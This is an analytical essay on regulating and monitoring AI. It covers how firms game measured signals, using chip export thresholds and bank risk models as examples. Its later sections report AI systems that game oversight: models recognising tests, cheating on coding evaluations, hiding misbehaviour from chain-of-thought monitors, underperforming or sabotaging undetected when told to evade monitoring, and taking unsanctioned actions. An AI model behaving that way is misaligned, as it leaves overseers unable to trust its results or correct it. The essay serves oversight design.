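Suppose a developer has 100 safety staff, and each area of work reduces risk in proportion to the square root of the staff assigned to it. If 50 people work on a danger that the regulator measures and 50 work on dangers it doesn't, the total reduction is 7.1 + 7.1 = 14.1. If the developer moves 40 people to the measured danger, the total becomes 9.5 + 3.2 = 12.6. The regulator sees a 34% improvement on the danger it measures, but the total reduction in risk has fallen by 11%.

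The three mechanisms have different implications for the number of signals.

| Mechanism | With few signals | With many signals |
|---|---|---|
| Past patterns break (Lucas) | The rule relies on few patterns, but fails badly if one of them changes | More patterns can change, and fitted weights become wrong when they do |
| A target loses its meaning (Goodhart) | Companies can concentrate on a few readings, which may be cheap to change | Changing every reading costs more, unless one trick changes them all |
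| Effort moves to measured tasks (Holmström and Milgrom) | Many tasks go unmeasured and lose effort | Fewer gaps remain, but tasks that nobody can measure compete with a longer list |

Adding signals therefore helps most with the third mechanism, and only if the new signals cover neglected work. Holmström and Milgrom proposed other remedies, including weaker rewards for the measured tasks and separate jobs for measurable and unmeasurable work. A developer could apply the second by giving the search for new kinds of danger to a team that isn't judged by test scores.

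### Banks' own models and export limits on chips

Detailed rules give companies many opportunities to skew the measurements they report, and German banks seem to have used them. From 2007, the international agreement Basel II let banks replace the regulator's fixed risk categories with their own statistical models. The lower a bank's estimate of a borrower's probability of default, the less capital it needed for the loan. Banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, so for some years a single bank had loans under both systems. Behn, Haselmann and Vig used this overlap to compare the systems in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022).

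They found that the banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual default rates. Loans made under the model-based system had lower risk weights than loans under the old one, but they defaulted more often and lost more money. An honest modeller could make this mistake after a few calm years, as in the simulation by Aikman and colleagues. But the banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew about the extra risk. The underestimates were also larger at banks that had more to gain from them.

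A supervisor would have found this hard to prove. Suppose a bank estimates a default rate of 1.5% and the true rate is 2.25%. Even if borrowers defaulted independently, the supervisor would need the outcomes of nearly 1,900 loans for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would then have to show which of the model's many assumptions was dishonest, even though each might be defensible on its own.

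Companies also get around simple thresholds, but more visibly. In October 2022, the US government restricted exports to China of chips useful for advanced AI. The main performance rule covered a chip only if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score multiplies trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, met both limits, with a score of 4,992 and a speed of 600 gigabytes per second.

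About a month later, Nvidia announced the A800 for Chinese customers. It had the same processing power, but its links to other chips ran at 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia later sold a similar version of its next chip as the H800. Slowing the links was only partly gaming, because it does make training a model on thousands of chips harder. But the chips remained very useful. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and released it in December 2024.

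The government revised the rule in October 2023. It dropped the condition on link speed, so processing power alone could bring a chip under the rule. It also limited processing power per unit of chip area, since a company could otherwise sell several small chips in place of a large one. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose processing score was 2,368 when the nearest limit was 2,400. The H20 was far weaker than Nvidia's best chips at raw calculation, but it had very fast memory, which matters a lot when a model generates text. In April 2025, the government began requiring a licence for the H20 too, although it agreed to grant licences a few months later.

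Simple thresholds have a further advantage, apart from how well they predict, which is that gaming them is easy to see. Anyone could read the A800's specifications and see what Nvidia had done, whereas Behn and colleagues needed confidential records of individual loans and years of defaults to show what the banks had done. An overseer who sees the gaming can repair the threshold, provided that it can act faster than the companies redesign their products. The first repair of the chip threshold took a year. The same visibility would help if a developer kept a model's training compute just below a legal threshold.

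The 2022 rule was also easy to escape because it covered only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia only had to lower the reading that was cheaper to change. The same reasoning applies to the voting rules discussed earlier. Suppose a company has three signals above their thresholds and could lower each one without reducing the danger, at costs of $2 million, $5 million and $9 million.

| The overseer acts if | Signals the company must change | Cost of escaping |
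|---|---|---|
| All three fire | The cheapest one | $2 million |
| At least two fire | The two cheapest | $7 million |
| Any one fires | All three | $16 million |

When thresholds are fixed, the any-one rule gives the most false alarms of the three rules, but it is also the hardest to game. It loses that advantage if a single change moves all three readings, for instance if the model learns to refuse anything worded like a test question. A company can game a weighted composite by moving only the signal that is easiest to change, as far as necessary.

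### Reporting only the best result

Companies can improve a monitored signal without changing the model if they choose which results to report. Shivalika Singh and colleagues studied this in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which examines Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. They found that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released its Llama 4 models.

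Choosing the best of many scores raises the result even if every version is identical. The researchers submitted two identical copies of one model and got scores 17 points apart. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 identical copies will score about 20 points too high on average. If the versions also differ in true quality by a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score will be about 28 points above the average version, and only half of that lead will come from higher quality.

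Private testing also gives a company more data on what voters like. The researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the ranking, while 83 models with publicly available weights together received less than 30%. In an experiment, training a model on such data more than doubled its win rate on a related test but did not produce a similar gain on a test of general knowledge. The operators of the ranking disputed some of the analysis and defended private testing as a way for companies to find the version people prefer.

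If companies choose which results to submit, selective reporting affects an overseer that monitors many signals more than one that monitors few. Suppose an average model takes 20 independent tests and the developer reports only the five best results. On average, those five will be about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. An overseer can prevent this by fixing the list of tests in advance and requiring developers to register each run before it starts. It would then know whether a reported score came from the only run or was the best of 27.

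### Leaning less on a signal that companies can game

An overseer that can't stop gaming can give the gamed signal less weight. Frankel and Kartik work out how much less. In a simple case of their model, a company has a true quality *q* and a gaming ability *g*. The two are independent, and each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The overseer estimates quality by multiplying the reading by a weight *w*. The more weight it gives the reading, the more a company gains by gaming, so

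reading = *q* + *wg*.

The estimate is *w* times the reading, or *wq* + *w*²*g*. Its error is therefore (*w* − 1)*q* + *w*²*g*, and since *q* and *g* are independent, the expected squared error is

(1 − *w*)² + *w*⁴.

The first term comes from using too little of the information about quality. The second comes from gaming and grows very quickly as the weight increases.

| How the overseer sets the weight | Weight | Expected squared error |
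|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reading | 0 | 1.00 |
| Commits to the best weight in advance | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Adjusts to each new set of data until the weight settles | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Assumes that nobody will game the reading | 1 | 1.00 |

An overseer that ignores gaming does no better than one that ignores the reading. It might notice this and refit the weight to the gamed data, but companies would then adjust and it would refit again. The weight settles when *w* = 1/(1 + *w*²), at about 0.68. This weight makes the best use of the data the overseer has, but a lower one would produce better data by reducing the incentive to game. A small cut adds almost no error from misusing the data, because that error is at its minimum, and it starts to reduce gaming immediately. Total error is lowest when 2*w*³ + *w* = 1, which gives 0.59.

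The lower weight is hard to maintain. Once companies have responded to a weight of 0.59, a weight of 0.74 would be more accurate. An overseer that then raises the weight to 0.74 will get a better estimate once, but companies will game more the next time. Frankel and Kartik point out that competition can make commitment impossible, because a bank that deliberately underused credit scores would lose out to banks that didn't. A single regulator has more freedom, but its staff would still have to explain why they were ignoring some of the information in the data.

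The weight should fall further if the signal is easier to game. If companies respond three times as strongly to the same incentive, the best weight is one third. The best weight also depends on which companies game the signal. Frankel and Kartik suggest that online sellers who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on their products. When gaming is weak and mostly raises the readings of bad companies, it narrows the gap between their readings and those of good companies, so the best weight can be above 1.

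In this model, gaming reduces accuracy only because some companies are better at it than others. If every company inflated its reading by the same known amount, the overseer could subtract that amount. A trick that every developer uses is therefore less of a problem for a regulator than one that only the richest can afford.

Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, use the same idea to set a threshold for approving an AI agent's actions. The overseer asks the agent how likely a proposed action is to succeed, rewards it for accuracy, and approves the action if the reported probability is high enough. The agent has a reason to exaggerate to win approval, but an overseer that knows how much the agent gains from approval can raise the threshold to compensate. The same analysis could apply to a developer that reports on its own model.

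Suppose the overseer wants to approve actions with at least an 80% chance of success. It uses a standard accuracy score, under which a developer that believes *p* but reports *r* loses $100 million × (*p* − *r*)² on average. If approval is worth $1 million, a developer will exaggerate by up to 10 percentage points, because $100 million × 0.1² = $1 million. The overseer should therefore require a report of 90%. A developer that believes 85% will report 90% and get approval, at an average cost of $250,000. A developer that believes 75% won't report 90%, because doing so would cost $2.25 million on average, more than the approval is worth.

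This works only if the penalty is large enough. In the example, if approval were worth more than $4 million, some developers below the 80% mark would gain by claiming certainty, and no threshold would separate them from the rest. A developer that claimed certainty and turned out to be wrong would have to lose at least 25 times what approval was worth. Few companies could pay such a penalty for a frontier model worth billions of dollars. The overseer also has to observe whether each action succeeded, so the method suits frequent, checkable actions much better than rare catastrophes.

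### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested rules of this kind using a smartphone app that recorded how participants in Kenya used their phones, but not what they said or wrote. Lenders there use similar data to decide who gets a small loan, and borrowers have learned to change their habits to get more credit. The study had 1,557 participants, according to an early version, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020).

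In some weeks of the experiment, participants got no incentive to change their phone use, which showed their natural behaviour. In others, the app paid them for one specific habit, such as three shillings for each text message they sent. The researchers used the responses to estimate how hard each habit was to change. Finally, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) to anyone whose phone use made them look like, for instance, a high earner. The app scored some participants with a standard rule and others with a rule designed to withstand manipulation. Some saw the formula and a calculator for their earnings, while others knew only which trait the app was predicting.

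In the researchers' model, the amount a person changes a habit equals the reward per action divided by a number for how hard that habit is to change. This number was 0.035 for sending texts and 0.591 for making calls. The standard rule for guessing income took off 0.395 cents for each text sent, so the model predicts that people would send 0.395/0.035, or about 11, fewer texts a week. The robust rule cut that penalty to 0.107 cents, which lowered the predicted drop to about 3 texts. It reduced the reward for calls by only 13%, because calls were harder to manipulate. Frankel and Kartik recommend the same remedy, and the robust rule applies it to each signal according to how easily people can game it.

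*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports the final results. Publishing the standard rule reduced its performance by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points), while publishing the robust rule reduced performance by 9.3% (standard error 4.2 points). The robust rule therefore prevented more than half of the loss, though the exact share is uncertain.

Phone use explained only about 2% of the differences in participants' income, so the rules for guessing income were poor before anyone gamed them. Participants also had only a week to respond and a few dollars to gain, whereas a developer might have a year and a billion dollars at stake. The researchers tried to allow for learning by using focus groups to find the easiest ways to change each habit, then explaining those methods to all participants. A company with a strong incentive would probably still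 find tricks that the focus groups missed, so the estimated costs would be too high.

The method for measuring how hard signals are to manipulate applies to AI better than the percentages do. An overseer could pay an independent team to improve a model's score on each safety test without making the model safer, and record how much time and computation that took. Tests that the team beat in an afternoon should get little weight. Doing this for 200 signals would take work, but rough estimates may be enough. In a 2026 online appendix, Björkegren and colleagues built another rule by asking people how they would respond in hypothetical situations. By their model's predictions, this rule achieved about 80% of the improvement for guessing income, but none for guessing intelligence.

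In the experiment, the app produced more than 1,000 measures of phone use. Complicated measures, such as how much call length varied, were generally harder to manipulate than simple averages. But each rule the participants faced used only three measures, so that people could understand it. An overseer may also have to choose between a signal that companies can't easily game and one that outsiders can easily check.

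### Publishing the rule or hiding it

The usual defence against gaming is secrecy. An operator hides its scoring rule and refits it when performance declines. Björkegren and colleagues object that people may work out a hidden rule anyway, at a time nobody expects, and that repeated refitting may never settle or may settle on a poor rule. Taking the error of a hidden rule in their experiment as 100, the choice looks roughly like this:

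| Rule | Error if the secret holds | Error if people learn the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100 | 123 |
| Robust | about 100 | 109 |

The robust rule was about as accurate as the standard one when both were hidden, and considerably more accurate when both were public. An overseer should therefore design a rule that stays accurate when published, even if it plans to keep the rule secret. It can then decide separately whether to publish the rule, which in this experiment would increase error by at most about nine points.

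Detailed monitoring is easier to protect by secrecy than a short list of triggers. Honohan made a similar point about bank supervisors whose judgement follows no written rule. Suppose an overseer keeps a single threshold secret on a scale from 0 to 100 and tells each company only whether its model passed. A company that can adjust its score can submit a model at 50, then one at 25 or 75 depending on the result, and keep halving the range. Seven submissions locate the threshold to within one point. If the secret is a set of 200 weights, the company needs about 200 informative results, even if it learns the exact total each time. Frontier developers don't release that many models, although they could learn faster if the overseer let them test privately.

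Hiding the rule doesn't stop people from trying to game it. In the Kenyan experiment, participants who had to look like high earners without knowing the formula tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, although the formula rewarded more calls and fewer texts. These changes were too noisy to distinguish from chance, but they illustrate the risk that AI developers who have to guess what the overseer wants will spend effort on things that help neither safety nor their score.

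Keeping a trigger's threshold secret also removes much of the trigger's purpose. Outsiders can't tell whether the overseer responded when it promised to, and companies can't prepare safeguards in time. The overseer could also quietly move the threshold to spare a favoured company. These problems matter little for exploratory signals, which have no fixed response to verify.

An overseer can publish what it tests for, the threshold and the response, but keep the test questions secret. A developer could then prepare for the test only by making its model safer across the whole subject, which is what the overseer wants. The questions will leak eventually, so the overseer has to replace them and publish the old ones, which lets outsiders check whether they were fair. Secrecy doesn't work for training compute or link speed, because a company needs only the definition and the threshold to stay below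 the threshold. The overseer has to revise those signals quickly instead.

### Rules that make unsafe providers stay out

A regulator could give unsafe companies a financial reason not to enter the market, instead of trying to catch them. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) study when this can work perfectly, meaning that all companies that meet a requirement, and only those, enter the market. They assume that the regulator can't inspect a model and sees only a sample of its results.

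In one proposed scheme, a provider pays a fee to enter and chooses a licence from a menu. The licence sets how much the provider may earn for each possible test result. One experiment uses a fee of 15 and a maximum payoff of 250. Suppose, for simplicity, that a provider earns 250 if it passes a test and nothing if it fails. It will then expect a profit only if its chance of passing is above 15/250, or 6%. An unsafe provider with a 5% chance of passing would expect to earn 12.5, which is less than the fee, so it stays out. A safe provider with an 80% chance would expect to earn 200, so it enters. The scheme can therefore deter unsafe providers even if the test makes mistakes, and the regulator never has to prove that anyone is unsafe.

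Singh and colleagues prove that a suitable menu exists if and only if the set of failing result distributions is closed and convex. *Closed* means, roughly, that a provider exactly on the limit counts as failing, and *convex* means that any random mixture of failing models also counts as failing. The set of probabilities used earlier to compare monitoring plans is also closed and convex.

The reason for the second condition is short. Suppose two models both fail and a provider sends a share *λ* of its users to the first and the rest to the second. Under any licence, the provider's expected earnings are

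*λ* × (earnings with model 1) + (1 − *λ*) × (earnings with model 2).

If neither model can earn back the fee, no mixture of them can either. So if the regulator's requirement classifies the mixture as safe, the regulator must either admit an unsafe provider or exclude one that complies.

A checklist usually creates this problem. Suppose a regulator tests models with hostile requests, and no answer helps with both weapons and hacking. The regulator requires that fewer than 10% of answers help with weapons and fewer than 10% help with hacking.

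| Service | Weapons help | Hacking help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2% | 14% | Fails |
| Model 2 | 14% | 2% | Fails |
| Half of users sent to each | 8% | 8% | Passes |

The provider has met both limits without improving either model. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, a provider mixed three forbidden distributions in equal parts. A regulator that compared the mixture with each forbidden distribution separately granted a licence, but one that also ruled out mixtures of them did not.

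Whether the mixture is a real loophole depends on the harm. If only the average number of harmful answers matters, the mixed service is as good as a single model with rates of 8%, and the regulator should allow it. But suppose each model gives harmful answers to its own fixed set of questions. Someone who repeats each hacking question until both models have received it could then get help with up to 16% of such questions (14% from one model and 2% from the other), so the 10% limit would not protect against that person.

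The regulator can close the gap by also failing any result that a mixture of failing models could produce. In the example, this means limiting the two kinds of harmful answer to less than 10% in total. That rule also fails an honest provider with rates of 6% and 6%, which meets both original limits. A regulator could instead set a single threshold on a weighted average from the start. This always meets the condition, because a mixture of two models that fail the threshold also fails it.

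This counts against long lists of binding requirements, though not against collecting many measurements, because each new requirement adds another way to fail and usually makes the failing set less regular. It also conflicts with the earlier result on how hard rules are to game. A rule that acts when any one signal fires is the hardest to escape by changing readings, but providers can exploit it with mixtures. The 2022 chip rule had the opposite properties. It applied only when two conditions held together, which makes the forbidden set convex, but Nvidia escaped it by changing one number. An overseer that uses a checklist can limit the damage by applying it to each model separately and forbidding providers to pool results, but enforcing this requires more access than Singh and colleagues assume.

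Their guarantee assumes that the provider wants profit and knows whether its model is safe. A provider that wrongly believes its model is safe will enter, and so will one that cares more about prestige than profit. Regulators don't currently use test results to cap what AI companies earn, though Singh and colleagues note that penalties could have the same effect. The test results also have to contain some evidence of the danger. If a failure occurs once in a million uses and the regulator samples a thousand, an unsafe provider will produce almost the same results as a safe one. To keep the unsafe provider out, the regulator would have to set terms so harsh that the safe provider would barely expect to recover its fee.

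## How AI systems respond to being monitored

Companies game a signal because they know the rule and benefit from doing so. An AI system's behaviour can also change under monitoring, sometimes even when the system has no information about the rule.

Training adjusts a model so that highly scored behaviour becomes more likely. If a monitor's reading forms part of the score, behaviour that produces good readings becomes more common, whether or not it is safe. This training pressure does not require the model to intend anything. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, and a model that has it may behave better in tests than in use. Score-seeking means pursuing the score itself, for instance by finding the answers to a test instead of solving the problems.

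Training pressure, evaluation awareness and score-seeking need different remedies. An overseer can relieve training pressure by leaving a signal out of training, but that does little about a model that already recognises tests. More realistic tests help against evaluation awareness but won't stop a model that seeks a high score in every setting. The three problems can also occur together, since training that rewards scores may produce a model that seeks them.

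### Keeping a signal out of training

Suppose a model cheats on 10% of its tasks. It usually cheats in an ordinary way, which a monitor catches nine times out of ten, but sometimes in a hidden way, which the monitor catches only one time in ten. The developer then trains the model to avoid whatever the monitor flags.

| Share of tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cheating | 8% | 1% |
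| Hidden cheating | 2% | 4% |
| All cheating | 10% | 5% |
| Flagged by the monitor | 7.4% | 1.3% |

Flags have fallen by 82%, but cheating has only halved. The monitor used to catch 74% of the cheating and now catches 26%.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's view, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) consider it useful to monitor a model during training. They warn, however, that a developer may want to avoid training on the monitor's output, because the model could learn to hide bad behaviour instead of dropping it. METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, credited OpenAI with not training GPT-5.6 Sol against its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR added that it might worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, since that model might have learned to evade detection.

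A developer who withholds a signal from training gives up the most direct way to correct the misbehaviour it reveals. In the example, cheating stays at 10% unless the developer finds another remedy, such as repairing the tasks that rewarded cheating. Training on the monitor removes seven ordinary cases per hundred tasks but adds two hidden ones. On that count alone, withholding is better only if a hidden case does more than 3.5 times as much harm as an ordinary one. Training on the monitor also makes it less accurate, which strengthens the case for withholding, especially if the developer fears one very harmful act more than many small ones.

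A developer can also use the monitor to reject finished models. Suppose 30% of training runs produce a sound model, 60% produce one that cheats visibly and 10% produce one that cheats undetected. If the developer rejects every model that the monitor flags, 75% of the remaining models are sound and 25% cheat undetected. Rejection doesn't change the ratio of sound models to undetected cheats, because it doesn't teach other models to hide. But if the developer keeps redesigning its training until the monitor stops flagging models, it is in effect training on the monitor, only more slowly.

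Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, take nearly the opposite approach. They argue that models learn to exploit a fixed monitor, so they train the monitor along with the model and keep changing the rewards of both. They tested this with a small language model that wrote programs and another that checked them. The method reduced hallucinations (wrong answers presented as correct) by up to 52% compared with their best alternatives. Programming suits this method because researchers can run the code to check whether it works. A developer looking for concealed sabotage usually has no comparable way to check the monitor.

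An overseer can collect a signal without using it in training. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, distinguishes the ability to monitor from the use of what monitoring finds. In his theoretical model, better monitoring gives the overseer more options, but full disclosure isn't always best because using the information can change behaviour that the overseer doesn't see.

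### Models that recognise a test

Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint study with OpenAI, examines scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. OpenAI reported that covert actions in the tests then fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, but warned that the models' growing awareness of being tested may have affected the results.

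After this training, o3 mentioned that it might be in a test in 4.5% of cases, up from 2.3%, and o4-mini did so in 5.5%, up from 0.9%. When the researchers removed such remarks from the models' reasoning, or inserted them, the rate of covert actions changed. This is good evidence that awareness of being tested affects behaviour.

The awareness of being tested that the models put in writing can explain very little of the fall in covert actions. If o3 had never acted covertly when it mentioned a test and had otherwise behaved as before, its rate of covert actions would have fallen only from 13% to about 12.7%. The rest of the fall must come from a real change in behaviour or from awareness that the model did not write down, and the study's results cannot show how much came from each.

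In a separate experimental run, OpenAI trained a model for capability, with no safety training. Evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%, so a model can become better at spotting tests even if nobody trains it to look safe. This was a single run, and the figures come from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. They don't show how often the model would wrongly suspect a test in ordinary use, or how often the suspicion would change its behaviour.

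Later work suggests that the rise was not limited to that run. In the version of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* published by OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report that reasoning about how a task will be graded or overseen increased during capability training in o3 and newer models, across diverse training environments.

Reasoning about a grader may be harmless, so OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes metagaming, which covers all such reasoning, from oversight gaming, in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. The trade publication Forkast reports that Apollo found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples when the model reasoned at length. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 20.6% because the models and tests differed.

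Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure and always behaves well when it recognises a test. Then only the tests it didn't recognise provide evidence about how it behaves elsewhere.

| Tests recognised | Informative tests | Highest failure rate consistent with the results (5% level) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 41% | 590 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 50 | 5.8% |

If a model recognises 41% of the tests, this does little damage as long as the tests it doesn't recognise are just as demanding. However, the most contrived scenarios may be the easiest to recognise, and testers often need them to test for rare and serious dangers. The overseer also can't be sure which row applies, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

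### Models that pursue the score

In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

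| Scoring of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval in the middle row is so wide. Scoring them as failures may underrate a model that could have solved the tasks honestly, while scoring them as successes credits the model for answers it got by cheating. Even 11.3 hours isn't a safe lower bound, because any cheating METR missed counts as success under every method.

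A regulator's trigger set at 24 hours would fire under two of the three scoring methods, so its definition has to include the scoring method. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

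The amount of cheating is worth reporting, although it isn't a fixed property of the model. METR believes the instructions and the wording of the tasks can affect it.

Adding more measurements may not solve the problem either. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built examples in which several measurements all looked good although the desired outcome had not occurred. In one set, a short program might remove a diamond from a virtual vault, and three measurements checked whether the diamond was still there. In half of the cases in the harder part of the training data, all three indicated that the diamond was safe, but it was missing in a fifth of those cases. If each measurement had independently been wrong 5% of the time when the diamond was missing, all three would have been wrong in only about one such case in 8,000.

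The researchers chose these proportions and wrote the tampering themselves, so the data can't be used to estimate how often AI systems tamper. But the data do illustrate that the monitored system itself, like other common causes, can make several signals fail together. The detection methods the researchers tested beat simple alternatives on most of the data sets but fell short of the best achievable performance.

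### Reading a model's reasoning

A monitor can look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning as well as in its actions. OpenAI reported that this was harder with GPT-6 Astra. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. Forkast reports control scores of 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes the system card as describing a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could use the reasoning.

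When OpenAI's testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected and could sometimes complete sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid messages in ordinary-looking text, so the company thinks the danger may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

OpenAI also reported that Astra was better aligned than Sol, meaning that it more often stayed within the limits its developers intended. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But like the blocking rate in Anthropic's report, the number of flags also depends on how much the monitors miss. If the monitors had detected 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and 40% of Astra's, both models would have misbehaved equally often. OpenAI's other alignment tests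 also favoured Astra, so a real improvement is plausible, but the flags alone can't establish its size.

When testers instruct a model to evade monitoring, the results show what it can do, but not how often it would evade monitoring without being told to. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, Brunnermeier (2026) says the same limit applies to experiments in which models tried to disable oversight. He also cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which AI agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the providers' cybersecurity safeguards, so the 8% rate applies only to those conditions.

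Constructed tests can also make a model look worse than it is in ordinary use. OpenAI chose some test conversations because earlier models handled them badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average use. To estimate how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, an overseer needs a random sample of that use.

Forkast reports that monitors that saw only a model's actions did better with Astra than with Sol. An overseer could therefore give more weight to actions, but would lose some of the early warning that written reasoning gives when a model plans an action before taking it.

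### How often to check

Random checks may deter misbehaviour as well as measure it. Suppose a deviation from the rules gains 5, a penalty costs 50 and a check detects 80% of deviations. If the overseer checks a share *p* of occasions, the expected penalty for deviating is

*p* × 0.8 × 50 = 40*p*.

This is at least as large as the gain when *p* is at least 12.5% (one occasion in eight). If the penalty also takes away the gain, 11.4% is enough. The required share rises quickly as detection gets worse.

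| Deviations that a check detects | Occasions to check |
|---|---|
| 80% | 12.5% |
| 40% | 25% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 10% | 100% |

If monitorability is below 10%, even checking everything would not deter anyone. A fall in monitorability can therefore make a plan much more expensive or stop it from working.

The overseer has to choose which occasions to check at random, because a model that learned that every eighth one is checked could misbehave on the other seven. It should also choose from completed work where possible, because a model might recognise a staged test, but an ordinary task contains no sign that it will be reviewed later. Irreversible actions still need the advance limits described earlier.

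The calculation assumes that an AI system responds to penalties, which is doubtful. As Brunnermeier points out, a human trader knows that breaking a limit may lead to dismissal or prosecution. An AI system has no career or legal liability of this kind, and its behaviour depends on its objective, its training, its operating limits and the information it receives. Fining a developer may change its conduct, but it doesn't alter a model already in use.

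Penalties can work through training without any fear of punishment. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" only to mean that training makes a behaviour more likely. If deviating earns a training score of 5 and detection subtracts 40, the average score for deviating is 5 − 40*p*, where *p* is the probability of detection. Honest work scores zero, so training makes deviation rarer once *p* exceeds 12.5%, even if the model contains no information about the checks.

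But training can affect some kinds of deviation differently from others. Suppose the 20% of deviations that checks miss all have something in common. Those deviations earn 5 and never lose anything, so training makes them more common however often the overseer checks. An average detection rate of 80% doesn't show this, so the overseer should estimate the rate separately for each kind of deviation it knows about.

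A model might also respond to being told that checks are frequent, because it has learned from text written by people who respond that way. The overseer can test this by announcing different check rates on randomly chosen tasks. It would need about 435 tasks in each group for an 80% chance of noticing a fall in deviations from 10% to 5%. If the announcement makes no difference, the checks detect deviations but don't deter them. Checking 12.5% of occasions, with each check catching a deviation 80% of the time, finds one deviation in ten, which is poor protection if the other nine go ahead.

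Agarwal and colleagues also model the checker's incentives. Suppose a checker earns 10 for each deviation caught, pays 1 for every check and loses another 1 for questioning honest work. Checking pays only while the share of honest work is below

(10 − 1)/(10 + 1) = 82%.

If the model's honesty rises above 82%, the checker gains by stopping, and the model then gains by deviating again. With perfect detection, the balance point is reached when the checker reviews 5/50, or 10%, of the work. Doubling the penalty to 100 would halve this rate to 5% but leave honesty at 82%, because honesty at the balance point depends only on the checker's rewards. Agarwal and colleagues find that this balance is generally unstable, so they keep adjusting the rewards. An overseer can avoid the problem more simply by fixing the rate of checks in advance and choosing the work at random, as long as it keeps checking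 even when it finds nothing.

### Acting on several readings

An overseer may learn little about a model from a single reading, so it might collect several before responding. *Blackwell Boundaries* (Liu, 2026) applies a theory for comparing sources of information to this kind of repeated monitoring. In its setup, an AI agent either works honestly or deviates in one of two ways, which could be exploiting the scoring rule and concealing its actions. Each period, the monitor gives one of two readings, called green and red here.

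| Behaviour | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 50% | 50% |
| Exploiting the score | 40% | 60% |
| Concealment | 73.3% | 26.7% |

The overseer collects *n* readings and restricts the agent if any of them is red. Let *g* be the gain from deviating, *L* the agent's loss from a restriction, and *δ* the value today of one unit received a period later. Liu's condition for deterring each deviation is

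*g* ≤ *δ*ⁿ × (chance of restriction) × *L*,

with chances of 1 − (3/5)ⁿ for exploiting the score and 1 − (4/15)ⁿ for concealment.

These chances don't match the rule. They are correct if the overseer restricts the agent after any green reading. For red readings, they should be 1 − (2/5)ⁿ and 1 − (11/15)ⁿ. The condition also leaves out the honest agent, which faces restriction with a chance of 1 − (1/2)ⁿ. A penalty deters only to the extent that deviating makes it more likely:

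*g* ≤ *δ*ⁿ × (chance if deviating − chance if honest) × *L*.

The next table gives the chances of restriction after three readings.

| Rule | Honest work | Exploiting the score | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict after any red | 87.5% | 93.6% | 60.6% |
| Restrict after any green | 87.5% | 78.4% | 98.1% |

Under either rule, one of the deviations makes restriction less likely than honest work does. A heavier penalty would then encourage that deviation.

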